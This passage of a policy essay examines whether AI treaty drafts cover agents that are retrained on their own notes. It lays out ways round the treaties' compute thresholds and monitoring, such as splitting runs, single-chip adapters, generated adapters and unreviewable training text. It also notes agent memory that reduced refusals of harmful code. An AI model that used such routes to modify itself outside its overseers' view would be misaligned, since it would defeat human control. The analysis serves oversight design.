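Enforcement is harder. The MIRI draft requires any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, to be in a monitored facility. Dennis and colleagues needed only one A100, an older chip, for an hour and a half. Such a run could take place outside a monitored facility, where inspectors would have no routine way of noticing it.

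Inspectors might also miss adapter training inside a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors could connect chips with slow cables. The chips could then still run existing models but not train large ones, which requires fast links between chips. An adapter that trains on a single chip doesn't need those links, so inspectors would have to rely on other measures in the draft, such as operators' declarations of what their chips are doing and repeat runs to check them.

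### If only changes the AI starts are covered

Suppose a coding agent writes notes all day, then chooses some of them in the evening and starts a fine-tuning run on itself. A rule against changes that an AI starts would cover this. Now suppose the agent prepares the same files, but a developer starts the run. The training data and the resulting weights could be identical, but a rule that depends only on who starts the training would not apply. The two-step route would then be open as long as a person was willing to start each run.

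Automatic schedules fall between these cases. PEAM, the Minecraft agent, trains when a skill starts failing more often, and Behrouz and colleagues' sleep method trains after a set number of steps. People wrote both schedules in advance, but nobody decides on each update. The PEAM agent has more influence over the timing, since its own failures help trigger training. A rule about who starts a change would have to specify whether a person's standing instruction counts as that person's decision.

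The scientists' red line depends on approval, and it is unclear whether a developer who starts the run has given it. On a loose reading, typing the command is both approval and assistance, and a company could even approve a year of nightly updates in advance. On a strict reading, explicit approval means that somebody knew what the update contained and agreed to it, so a developer who hasn't opened the files hasn't given it. The red line is a statement of principle and doesn't settle which reading is right.

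Who starts the training matters much less under *A Narrow Path*, because its condition concerns the AI's role. In Dennis and colleagues' process, Claude chose the lessons from the transcripts and wrote all the training conversations, which looks like a major role in improving another model. An ordinary timer is not a found system, since a person wrote its code, but using one to launch the run wouldn't change Claude's contribution.

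Cursor's retraining of Composer is harder to classify. Composer's behaviour supplies the examples, but people choose the data, define the reward and decide whether to release each version. Critics of *A Narrow Path* argue that any line between major and minor contributions will be either too strict for developers to accept or too loose to matter, and that developers will have strong reasons to test it. For example, a company could present writing training data from notes as reformatting existing text, although Zweiger and colleagues found that how a model rewrites a passage strongly affects how much the trained model learns.

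### If only large runs are covered

The nightly adapter is far below the compute thresholds in the MIRI draft. Training takes about 6 FLOP per weight for each token, of which 2 are for processing the token and 4 for calculating the corrections. Dennis and colleagues trained a model with about 7.6 billion weights on some 18,000 short conversations, eight times over. If each conversation has 150 tokens, which is an assumption, the calculation is:

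18,000 × 150 × 8 = 21.6 million tokens

21.6 million × 7.6 billion × 6 ≈ 9.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

This is about 10¹⁸ FLOP, one ten-thousandth of the 10²² reporting threshold. The true figure is probably somewhat lower for conversations of that length, because training an adapter doesn't require computing corrections for the frozen weights. This reduces the compute to about 4 FLOP per weight and the total to about 6.6 × 10¹⁷.

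The training time gives an upper limit on the run's computation that doesn't depend on the length of the conversations. The draft rates an H100 at 990 trillion operations per second at the precision it uses for counting. Even at full speed, an H100 could perform about 5.3 × 10¹⁸ operations in an hour and a half, and the A100 is slower. The run therefore used less than a thousandth of the reporting threshold.

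Even with a trillion weights, a run on the same data would use about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, just over 1 per cent of the threshold.

The second step falls well below a compute threshold because the training run is small, not because external memory is exempt. A run of the same size on textbooks, or on examples written by the company's staff, would also fall below it. If the drafters deleted the words about prompting from the treaty, an operator could still train the adapter every night without telling anyone.

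Scher and colleagues deliberately left room for small runs. They wanted a threshold that hobbyists would not cross by accident, and they report that models trained with about 10²² FLOP have so far seemed innocuous. That reasoning suits a model trained from scratch better than an update. A nightly run may start from a model that took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the run's own FLOP count measures the compute used for the update, not what the updated model can do. The lower ceiling for post-training partly addresses this, but the reporting threshold is 10²² FLOP for both kinds of run.

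Scher and colleagues also warn that a major innovation that made much better use of fine-tuning would threaten the agreement. A method that turned a few days' notes into a large gain in general ability would be such an innovation. Existing consolidation methods are a long way from that. They have taught small models the facts of a project or raised scores on particular tasks.

### Writing the training data is not a training run

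The FLOP count also leaves out the compute used to prepare the data. When Claude reads transcripts and writes thousands of conversations, it optimises no parameters, so this isn't a training run under the MIRI definition, but it can take as much compute as the training. Running a model uses about 2 FLOP per active weight for each token. If the model writing the data had 200 billion active weights (an invented figure), writing 2.7 million tokens would take about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, slightly more than the adapter's training.

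SEAL mixes writing and training because it tests each self-edit by training copies of the model on it. Writing the self-edits doesn't count towards the thresholds, but all 750 trial training runs in a round do, even though SEAL discards the trained copies.

The treaty's definition that excludes prompting explicitly includes data generation and data curation. The same note may therefore fall into different categories depending on how it is used. An operator who lets the agent read the note in its context is using a form of prompting, but using the note to produce training examples is data generation. The earlier version of the treaty could restrict research that improved this procedure, but an operator who applies a known method below the reporting threshold does not need approval.

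### When many small runs add up

At 10¹⁸ FLOP a night, one user's updates would take 10,000 nights, or about 27 years, to reach 10²² FLOP. A company with 10,000 users would use that much every night, and one with 100,000 users would use 10²³, the limit for a post-training run. Whether the company has to report anything depends on what counts as one run.

The treaty's wording leaves unclear how many training runs a company performs when it trains an adapter for each user. It defines a training run as a process that optimises "an AI's parameters", with "AI" in the singular. If each user's adapter makes a separate AI, the company performs thousands of tiny runs. But if runs are counted by process, a single program that trains all the adapters overnight could be one large run.

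In the version they presented at a 2026 conference, Scher and colleagues describe the limit as one on "total training FLOP", which suggests adding runs together. But the draft's articles on definitions, training limits, chip clusters and restricted research contain no rule for adding them. The definition of a training run gives some support for aggregation, because it includes iterative self-play and large-scale hyperparameter searches, which both consist of many rounds. SEAL's repeated cycle of trial and selection fits this definition well, but nightly consolidation fits it less well because the agent does a day's work between runs and nobody knows in advance what the next run will contain.

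Whether training compute is counted per run or in total can make a large difference. Dennis and colleagues trained a fresh adapter each time on the facts from every conversation so far. With this method, if each night's new material took 10¹⁸ FLOP to train on, the second night's run would take 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, the third 3 × 10¹⁸, and so on. No single run would reach 10²² FLOP for 27 years, but the total would pass it on night 141. The total overstates how much training the current model has had, because each new adapter replaces the previous one.

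The total is more meaningful when an operator keeps updating the same weights, as Cursor does with Composer. Cursor hasn't had to disclose its model's size for this purpose, so this example uses invented figures to show the scale. Suppose an agent has 100 billion active weights and trains once on two billion tokens in each five-hour cycle. Each cycle uses 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, well below the reporting threshold. The total passes 10²² FLOP in the ninth cycle, after 45 hours, and 10²³ in the 84th, after 17.5 days. If each cycle is a separate run, the operator never has to report any of them.

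Someone could also split a run deliberately. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, the most a party can leave unmonitored in one cluster, would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP under favourable conditions. In a year, the same chips could complete about 50 runs just below the reporting threshold, for a total of 5 × 10²³ FLOP, five times the post-training limit.

The draft partly defends against this. The limit on unmonitored chips restricts how fast a small operator could go, and the research article restricts training methods designed to evade the thresholds. However, a company that updates its model every few hours because its users' needs change isn't designing a method to evade the thresholds. If a threshold applies separately to each run, this ordinary continual learning could still add up to a large change.

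### Borderline techniques

Methods that store experience as numbers without fine-tuning the original weights are harder to classify. No court or treaty body has interpreted the MIRI definitions, so the table gives their most natural reading. The last column assumes a ban on any change to "the weights", with no further definition.

| Technique | A training run under the MIRI draft? | Covered by a simple ban? |
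|---|---|---|
| Notes, retrieval, compaction and edited memory files | No | No |
| Trained adapter | Yes | Only if added weights count |
| Sleep phase with new experts | Yes | Probably, since the experts are part of the model |
| Trained prompt tokens | Arguable | Probably not |
| Adapter generated in one pass | Probably not | Only if added weights count |
| Fast weights | Probably not | Arguable |
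| Weights edited by least squares | Probably yes | Yes |

Trained prompt tokens are a borderline case because training adjusts them the same way it adjusts weights, but they enter the model as input. They influence how information moves through the network, but so does an ordinary prompt. A definition based on the training procedure would include them, while one based on where the numbers are would probably exclude them.

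The generated adapter is the most useful option for someone trying to get around the rule. Training CLAM's hypernetwork is clearly a training run, but the trained hypernetwork then turns each user's conversations into an adapter in one pass, without any search or gradient calculation on those conversations. An operator could argue that this is just running a finished model, even though the base model then works with altered weights. A regulator could answer that the definition includes "other search/learning methods" and that the system has plainly learned something. But the definition requires a process that optimises parameters, and a single pass that outputs an adapter doesn't obviously do that.

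A ban on weight changes could also be too broad if it covered fast weights, which change with every token. If each change counted as a modification, the model could not process any text without violating the ban. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, fast weights reset to zero at the start of each problem, which makes them resemble working memory. The case for treating them as lasting changes would be stronger if a company saved them between sessions.

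Mazzawi and colleagues use least squares to convert an instruction into a weight edit. Least squares finds the values that minimise an error, which is a form of optimisation, so the method probably counts as a training run even though it involves no gradient training. But the edit takes so little computing that a compute threshold would not affect it.

### Arguments for leaving memory out of the rule

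One argument for the exemption is that external memory already changes what an agent does. Hippo improved agents' success on web tasks and software repair without changing their weights, and notes written by Qwen3-Coder roughly halved its refusals of requests for harmful code. An operator who wants an agent to learn from experience can often get much of the benefit from external memory alone, so a ban on then training the weights on that memory would prevent less than the two-step argument suggests.

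This argument can also count against the exemption. If regulators care about what agents can do, they have reason to watch any way agents improve. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* expects self-improvement to come from gains in models, tools and the software that coordinates agents. It plans ways to monitor systems that "can modify their own behavior", which describes an agent with a good set of notes. On this view, the main gap is that an agent can improve without any training, which a ban on training from notes would not prevent.

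A change to weights is harder to undo than a note in external memory and can reach every user of the model, which is still a reason to treat weights differently.

A practical argument for exempting external memory is that regulating it would be hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues consider it much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than to verify that existing AIs aren't being used for dangerous work, and they expect controls on inference to be more invasive than controls on training. Regulating external memory would require controls on inference, because agents write notes as part of ordinary use. An inspector would have to distinguish a saved preference for the Polars library from a lesson that made the agent much better at AI research, and both might be a single line in a file.

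The exemption also gives developers a reason to keep lessons as text, which is easier to inspect than weight changes. A person can read the stored text before anyone trains on it, compare an entry with the session it came from, and remove it if it is wrong. The first step of the two-step route is therefore useful to a regulator, because it creates a readable record of what an agent is about to learn.

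### How much text a person could review

That benefit depends on someone reading the text, and consolidation produces a lot of it. Dennis and colleagues' list of lessons for one project is about 37,000 tokens, or roughly 28,000 words, which would take a little under two hours to read at 250 words a minute. The training conversations made from that list, at 150 tokens each, total 2.7 million tokens, or about two million words. Reading them at the same speed would take 135 hours, and the process is meant to run every night.

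A reviewer could read only the list, because the conversations are supposed to restate it. This would catch a lesson that was plainly harmful or that the user never gave. It might miss the false statement that Python has no `hmac.new()`, which looks plausible to anyone who doesn't check the documentation. It would also miss anything the rewriting model added. Reading a sample of the conversations would help with frequent mistakes but not rare ones, and might reveal nothing unusual if the data carried a hidden trait of the kind found in subliminal learning.

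Some methods have no complete set of training text to read in advance. In on-policy distillation, the student generates its answers during training, so a reviewer can inspect the teacher's note beforehand but not the text the student will train on. A sleeping model has no such note, because the information it consolidates is already stored as numbers.

Even the short lists become too much to read when many people use the system. If 10,000 users each produced a 37,000-token list every night, reading one night's lists would take about 18,000 hours, or a full working day for about 2,300 reviewers. A company would almost certainly give most of that work to another model. A person might still approve each update, but would be relying on that model's account of what the first model was about to learn.

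## Rules that would close the route and what they cost

The two-step route depends on text that an agent wrote and on a training run that no rule restricts. New rules could apply to the text, the training, or the updated model. Some of these rules already have supporters, while others follow only from the two-step argument and appear in neither MIRI's draft treaty nor ControlAI's plan.

### Barring training on text an agent wrote

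The most direct rule would ban training a model on an agent's notes, logs or summaries. Neither MIRI nor ControlAI proposes it in those terms. *A Narrow Path* comes closest, since an agent that writes training data could count as playing a major role in improving AI.

Such a rule would stop Dennis and colleagues' nightly adapters, but it would also stop much ordinary training. Developers routinely have models write practice problems and sample answers. Reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation both train a model on text it has just produced. Even a company that fine-tuned a model on its own software would break the rule if coding agents had written part of that software.

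A narrower rule could ban training only on records of an agent's work after release. A laboratory could still generate maths problems for training, but Cursor could not retrain Composer on users' sessions. A developer could get round the rule by reading the agent's notes and writing the training examples by hand. The rule might also not cover Behrouz and colleagues' sleep method, which consolidates information that nobody wrote down as notes.

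Inspectors can't tell from a model's weights who wrote the training text. They would need the text itself and a trustworthy record of where it came from, so this rule would work only if keeping such records were also required.

### Adding up the compute of successive updates

A regulator could instead keep a running total of the compute used on a model's updates, so that many small runs eventually reach a threshold. This rule also follows from the analysis of the two-step route. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* acknowledges that the counting rules are still ambiguous and that the effect of post-training on ability is uncertain, but doesn't propose a running total.

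The fairest total would count only the runs that produced the weights now in use, including those that trained any teacher model, and would leave out discarded adapters. If the teacher's runs were not counted, an operator close to the limit could distil its model into a fresh copy and start again near zero.

Inspectors could check some claims about a model's ancestry using only its answers. *AdaptPrint* (2026) describes a test that traced two fine-tuned Llama models to their source model this way. The test shows which model an operator started from, but not how many times the operator then updated it.

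A running total would treat all updates alike, so a company that trained away a dangerous fault would draw on the same allowance as one that taught its model new skills. The threshold would also become outdated. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, 10²² FLOP would achieve two years from now what takes 9 × 10²² FLOP today. The treaty's limits on research are meant to slow this decline, but a national law without them would have to lower its threshold repeatedly.

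### When a run fits on one graphics card

A running total also depends on operators reporting their runs. MIRI concedes that inspectors probably can't reliably monitor even a cluster of 16 H100s, the largest its draft treaty leaves unregistered. It accepts this partly because such a cluster would need 730 days to reach the treaty's absolute limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, and somebody might notice in that time.

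MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) considers an evader who links thousands of small clusters over the internet. The draft already prohibited this, but "forbidden things aren't necessarily enforceable", so MIRI extended registration to any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI estimates that a secret frontier-scale run would then cost nearly twice as much and need five times as many sites. It expects countries to discover such a network by tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers and inspecting suspicious sites for links to others.

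These methods suit an operation in which technicians visit each of tens of thousands of sites. The single A100 that Dennis and colleagues used has at most 80 gigabytes of memory, a sixteenth of the new limit, and it needed no connection to other machines. A register of chips might show who owned the A100, but not what it was used for.

MIRI can reasonably reply that its treaty aims to prevent superintelligence, which nobody will train overnight on one graphics card. This reply doesn't work for a general rule against self-modification, because such a rule is supposed to cover small changes too. In practice, regulators could enforce the general rule mainly against companies that offer models to the public, since inspectors can examine their records and test their services.

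### Approving and testing every update

Another rule would require a person to approve each consolidated model, and the operator to repeat its safety tests, before anyone used it. The scientists already ask for explicit human approval in their red line from Beijing, and Cursor tests each version of Composer. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider testing after every change ideal, but infeasible for systems that change often and separately for each user.

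Automatic safety tests are probably practical even for nightly updates. A company that trained 10,000 adapters a night at an hour and a half each would use 15,000 processor-hours. A half-hour automatic test of each adapter would add 5,000 hours, or a third. But the company couldn't repeat red-teaming every night, because people need days or weeks to try to provoke harmful behaviour. Human approval of 10,000 updates would soon become a formality. A regulator could reserve full testing for weights that many users share and accept automatic tests for one customer's adapter, though any delay for testing would also hold up urgent repairs.

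It is also unclear who should give the approval. *When AI Models Can Continually Learn, Will Our Regulations Be Able to Keep Up?* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) describes a developer that takes effective steps to stop its model from discriminating by race. A software company adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent's daily use then gradually teaches it to discriminate. The agent didn't intend this and is the least able of the three to test for it. The developer has the expertise but no longer controls what the model learns.

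Wilf-Townsend, a law professor, argues that rules written for finished models may fail for the same reason. A threshold based on a model's original training becomes less informative as the model gains abilities in use, and there could eventually be at least as many models as users. He suggests that regulators might monitor models continuously, examine individual users' copies, or restrict how developers let models change. He doesn't choose among these options, but warns that monitoring individual copies could invade users' privacy. Restricting how models change intrudes less, but only if regulators can specify in advance which kinds of learning are safe.

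### Inspecting at intervals

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel proposes a lighter rule in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*. He argues that if a model's weights change every day, there is no longer a distinct moment between training and release when it can be tested, so governments that want safety evaluations should inspect companies monthly or quarterly.

Inspections would interfere less with ordinary updates than approving each one, but would miss more faults. With a new version every five hours, Composer would go through 144 versions in a 30-day month and about 437 in a quarter. An inspector who tested only the current version could miss a fault that appeared and disappeared between inspections. If the operator had to save every version, inspectors could test a random sample, which would partly solve this.

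Patel also thinks it would be a mistake to lock in safety rules now, because nobody knows what the technology will look like even in a year. However, some of his other predictions suggest that by the time regulators understood the technology, companies and their customers would have much more to lose from restrictions. He expects companies to offer cheaper service to customers who let models learn from their work, and customers to find it hard to leave a model that has months of experience with their organisation. A law could require inspections now and leave the tests open to revision.

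### Testing where learning could lead

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose evaluating how a model may change as it learns, as well as its current version. For a coding assistant, an evaluator might run 100 copies through simulated months of work with different developers. Some copies would get scripted tasks, others would work with simulated users who reacted to their answers, and others could choose what to do next. At regular intervals, the evaluator would pause learning and measure each copy's abilities and how readily it writes malware.

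The evaluator could then train a second model, called a predictive monitor, on these histories. The monitor would estimate how an assistant's behaviour was likely to change, given the assistant's current state and upcoming work. If long discussions of security flaws had often come before a fall in refusals, the monitor could warn the operator before a real customer's assistant changed in the same way.

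The paper describes two ways this could fail. Learning may be chaotic, meaning that tiny differences grow exponentially. If a difference of one part in a million doubled with every session, it would be as large as the original quantity after about 20 sessions, and the monitor's forecasts would be useless by then. Learning may also settle into one of several stable patterns depending on where it starts. All 100 simulated copies could end up harmless while an unusual customer's assistant settled into a dangerous pattern that the simulation never reached. Simulations can therefore reveal a dangerous pattern but cannot rule one out, however many copies are run.

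Developers could reduce the first problem by using updates that shrink differences between copies instead of magnifying them. If each update cut the difference by a tenth, about 12 per cent would remain after 20 updates. Developers could also limit how much a model learns before its next evaluation, and stop or reverse learning when forecasts become unreliable. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose these as voluntary practices and leave their connection to regulation for later work. The limit on learning between evaluations would be the easiest to turn into a rule, since an inspector could count the updates. The operator would lose some adaptation, because the model would have to stop learning at the limit.

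### Keeping the text and the training set

A retention rule would require operators to keep the agent's notes, the training examples made from them, and a record linking both to each version of the model. ENGRAM's archive and decision log already do much of this. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) report in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that the EU's AI Act requires developers to document their training processes and how they manage data, but a duty to keep every note would go further.

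Storage would be cheap. The 2.7 million tokens of training conversations for one project take up about 11 megabytes as text, so 10,000 users would need roughly 110 gigabytes a night. The greater drawback is the risk to privacy, because the archive would hold conversations from every user's working day, including addresses and passwords that somebody could steal.

Retention would also conflict with requests for deletion. Suppose a customer asks a company to erase an address that the company's assistant learned overnight. The company can delete the entry and the conversations made from it, then retrain the customer's adapter on the rest of the archive. Keeping an archive therefore helps the company comply, up to a point. But an inspector may later need the deleted entry to find out what the earlier adapter had learned. Retraining without one person's data would also be far more expensive for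 weights that many customers share, as with Composer.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have personal data erased, except where a law requires the holder to keep it, so a retention law could override an erasure request. The company could compromise by erasing the entry and keeping its hash, a short code calculated from the text that changes if the text does. An inspector who obtained a copy elsewhere could use the hash to confirm that it matched the erased entry. But anyone with the hash could recover a short entry, such as an address, by hashing every possible address until one matched, so the company would have to mix a secret value into the calculation.

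An inspector would also need to know that the operator had used the archived text in training. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, a system that checks this. It divides a training run into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model for a few steps. The operator stores the values at the edges of the blocks and hands over their hashes during training. Later, a protected area of a processor, which the operator can't tamper with, repeats a random selection of blocks and compares the results. If 1 per cent of the blocks were false, checking 100 at random would expose the fraud about 63 per cent of the time, and checking 300 about 95 per cent.

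Jin and colleagues report modest overhead, whereas cryptographic proofs can add up to 15 minutes to the time a 13-billion-parameter model takes to produce a single token. AFTUNE assumes that the customer supplies the training data. In consolidation, the agent and its operator supply the data, so a regulator would have to take the customer's role. The check can confirm that a declared run used the declared text, but not that a person wrote the text or that no undeclared run took place.

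### Checking which weights are in use

To find undeclared updates, a regulator could require operators to register a hash of every set of weights and every adapter, and to serve only registered versions. Ristea and Mavroudis support the principle because, they argue, a safety finding means little if nobody can tell which system it is about.

A model's name is currently weak evidence of which weights a service is running. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) points out that the name on a hosted service is only the provider's claim. According to *One Token Is Enough* (2026), an earlier study found that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave outputs inconsistent with the published weights. Ristea and Mavroudis sent the same request to six OpenAI model names 69,600 times between March and May 2026 and recorded the label OpenAI returned for the system that handled it. They received between 37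 and 223 different labels for each name, even when the name referred to a dated version that was supposed to stay fixed. But the labels also reflect software and hardware, so the variation doesn't show that the weights changed.

Outsiders can look for changes in a model's answers. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" and recorded the logarithms of the probabilities for the most likely next tokens. Their test compares the averages from two periods:

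*S* = average over tokens of | earlier mean − later mean |.

If the means for two tokens moved from −0.50 and −1.20 to −0.53 and −1.11, *S* would be (0.03 + 0.09) / 2 = 0.06. The program then repeatedly shuffles the measurements between the periods to see how often chance alone gives a difference that large. The test could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year per model at GPT-4.1's prices. Over four months, the researchers found 37 suspected changes across 189 services, 34 of them in models with published weights.

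This test has serious limits for detecting consolidation. Only 23 per cent of the services the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, returned the probabilities the test needs. The test can't distinguish new weights from new hardware, and adapters were hard to detect. After 256 steps, an adapter had changed a small Qwen model only about as much as one step of full fine-tuning. Dennis and colleagues' adapter was trained for some 18,000 steps, so it may be easier to detect, but only for the customer who uses it, because an inspector with a separate account would get answers from the unchanged base model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes another inexpensive outside test and considers adapters among the possible changes, but that test also can show only that something changed, not whether the operator had registered the change.

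Hardware can give a stronger guarantee. The operator runs the model in a protected area of the processor, which hashes the weights and signs each answer together with the hash. *Attestable Audits* (2025) links that hash to the result of a safety audit, so a user can check that the model answering is the one that passed. The signature in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) covers the adapter as well as the base model.

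This requires the operator's cooperation and special equipment, and Ristea and Mavroudis warn that it fails if the operator controls the whole signing system. They would use it for important regulatory decisions and rely on outside tests for routine monitoring. Routine compression to save money would also create work, because it changes a model's hash even if nobody has trained the model. The system in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* calculates the hash once, at startup, so it would not detect an adapter like CLAM's that a second network generated later from a conversation, unless the hardware measured the weights again.

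### Making text the easier choice

Some AI safety researchers want to make text-based learning so useful that developers have less reason to train on an agent's experience. Once companies have built tools for searching, correcting and sharing readable notes, they would have to give up those tools to store the lessons in weights instead. Developers could still train some lessons into the weights but keep the most safety-critical ones as text. In one candidate method, a second model reads an agent's attempts and their scores, then rewrites the agent's system prompt. The lessons stay readable, but the method doesn't yet perform as well as reinforcement learning on the weights.

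This approach forbids nothing, so there are no violations to detect. A government could encourage it by exempting agents with fixed weights from some of the testing required of other agents. This idea comes from the analysis, not from the researchers' argument.

Patel doubts that notes can ever be enough. He imagines a line of students who have never played the saxophone, each of whom plays once and leaves notes for the next. He argues that no notes would let a later student play well on the first attempt. But Tu's robot arm, which also had to learn a physical skill, improved far more with notes than with adapters, though it remained unreliable.

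Companies have commercial reasons both for and against storing a customer's memories in model weights. Patel estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3 uses its hardware efficiently only when it generates more than 2,400 sequences at once from the same weights. Giving one person a separate full set of weights could therefore be over a hundred times less efficient, which is a reason to use notes or small adapters for individuals. But a customer can take a file of notes to a competitor more easily than a change to a company's weights, so companies also have a reason to prefer the weights.

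Ye and colleagues' results with edited lessons suggest that better notes would also make better training data. If governments encouraged good note-keeping without restricting training on the notes, they could make the second step of the route more rewarding.
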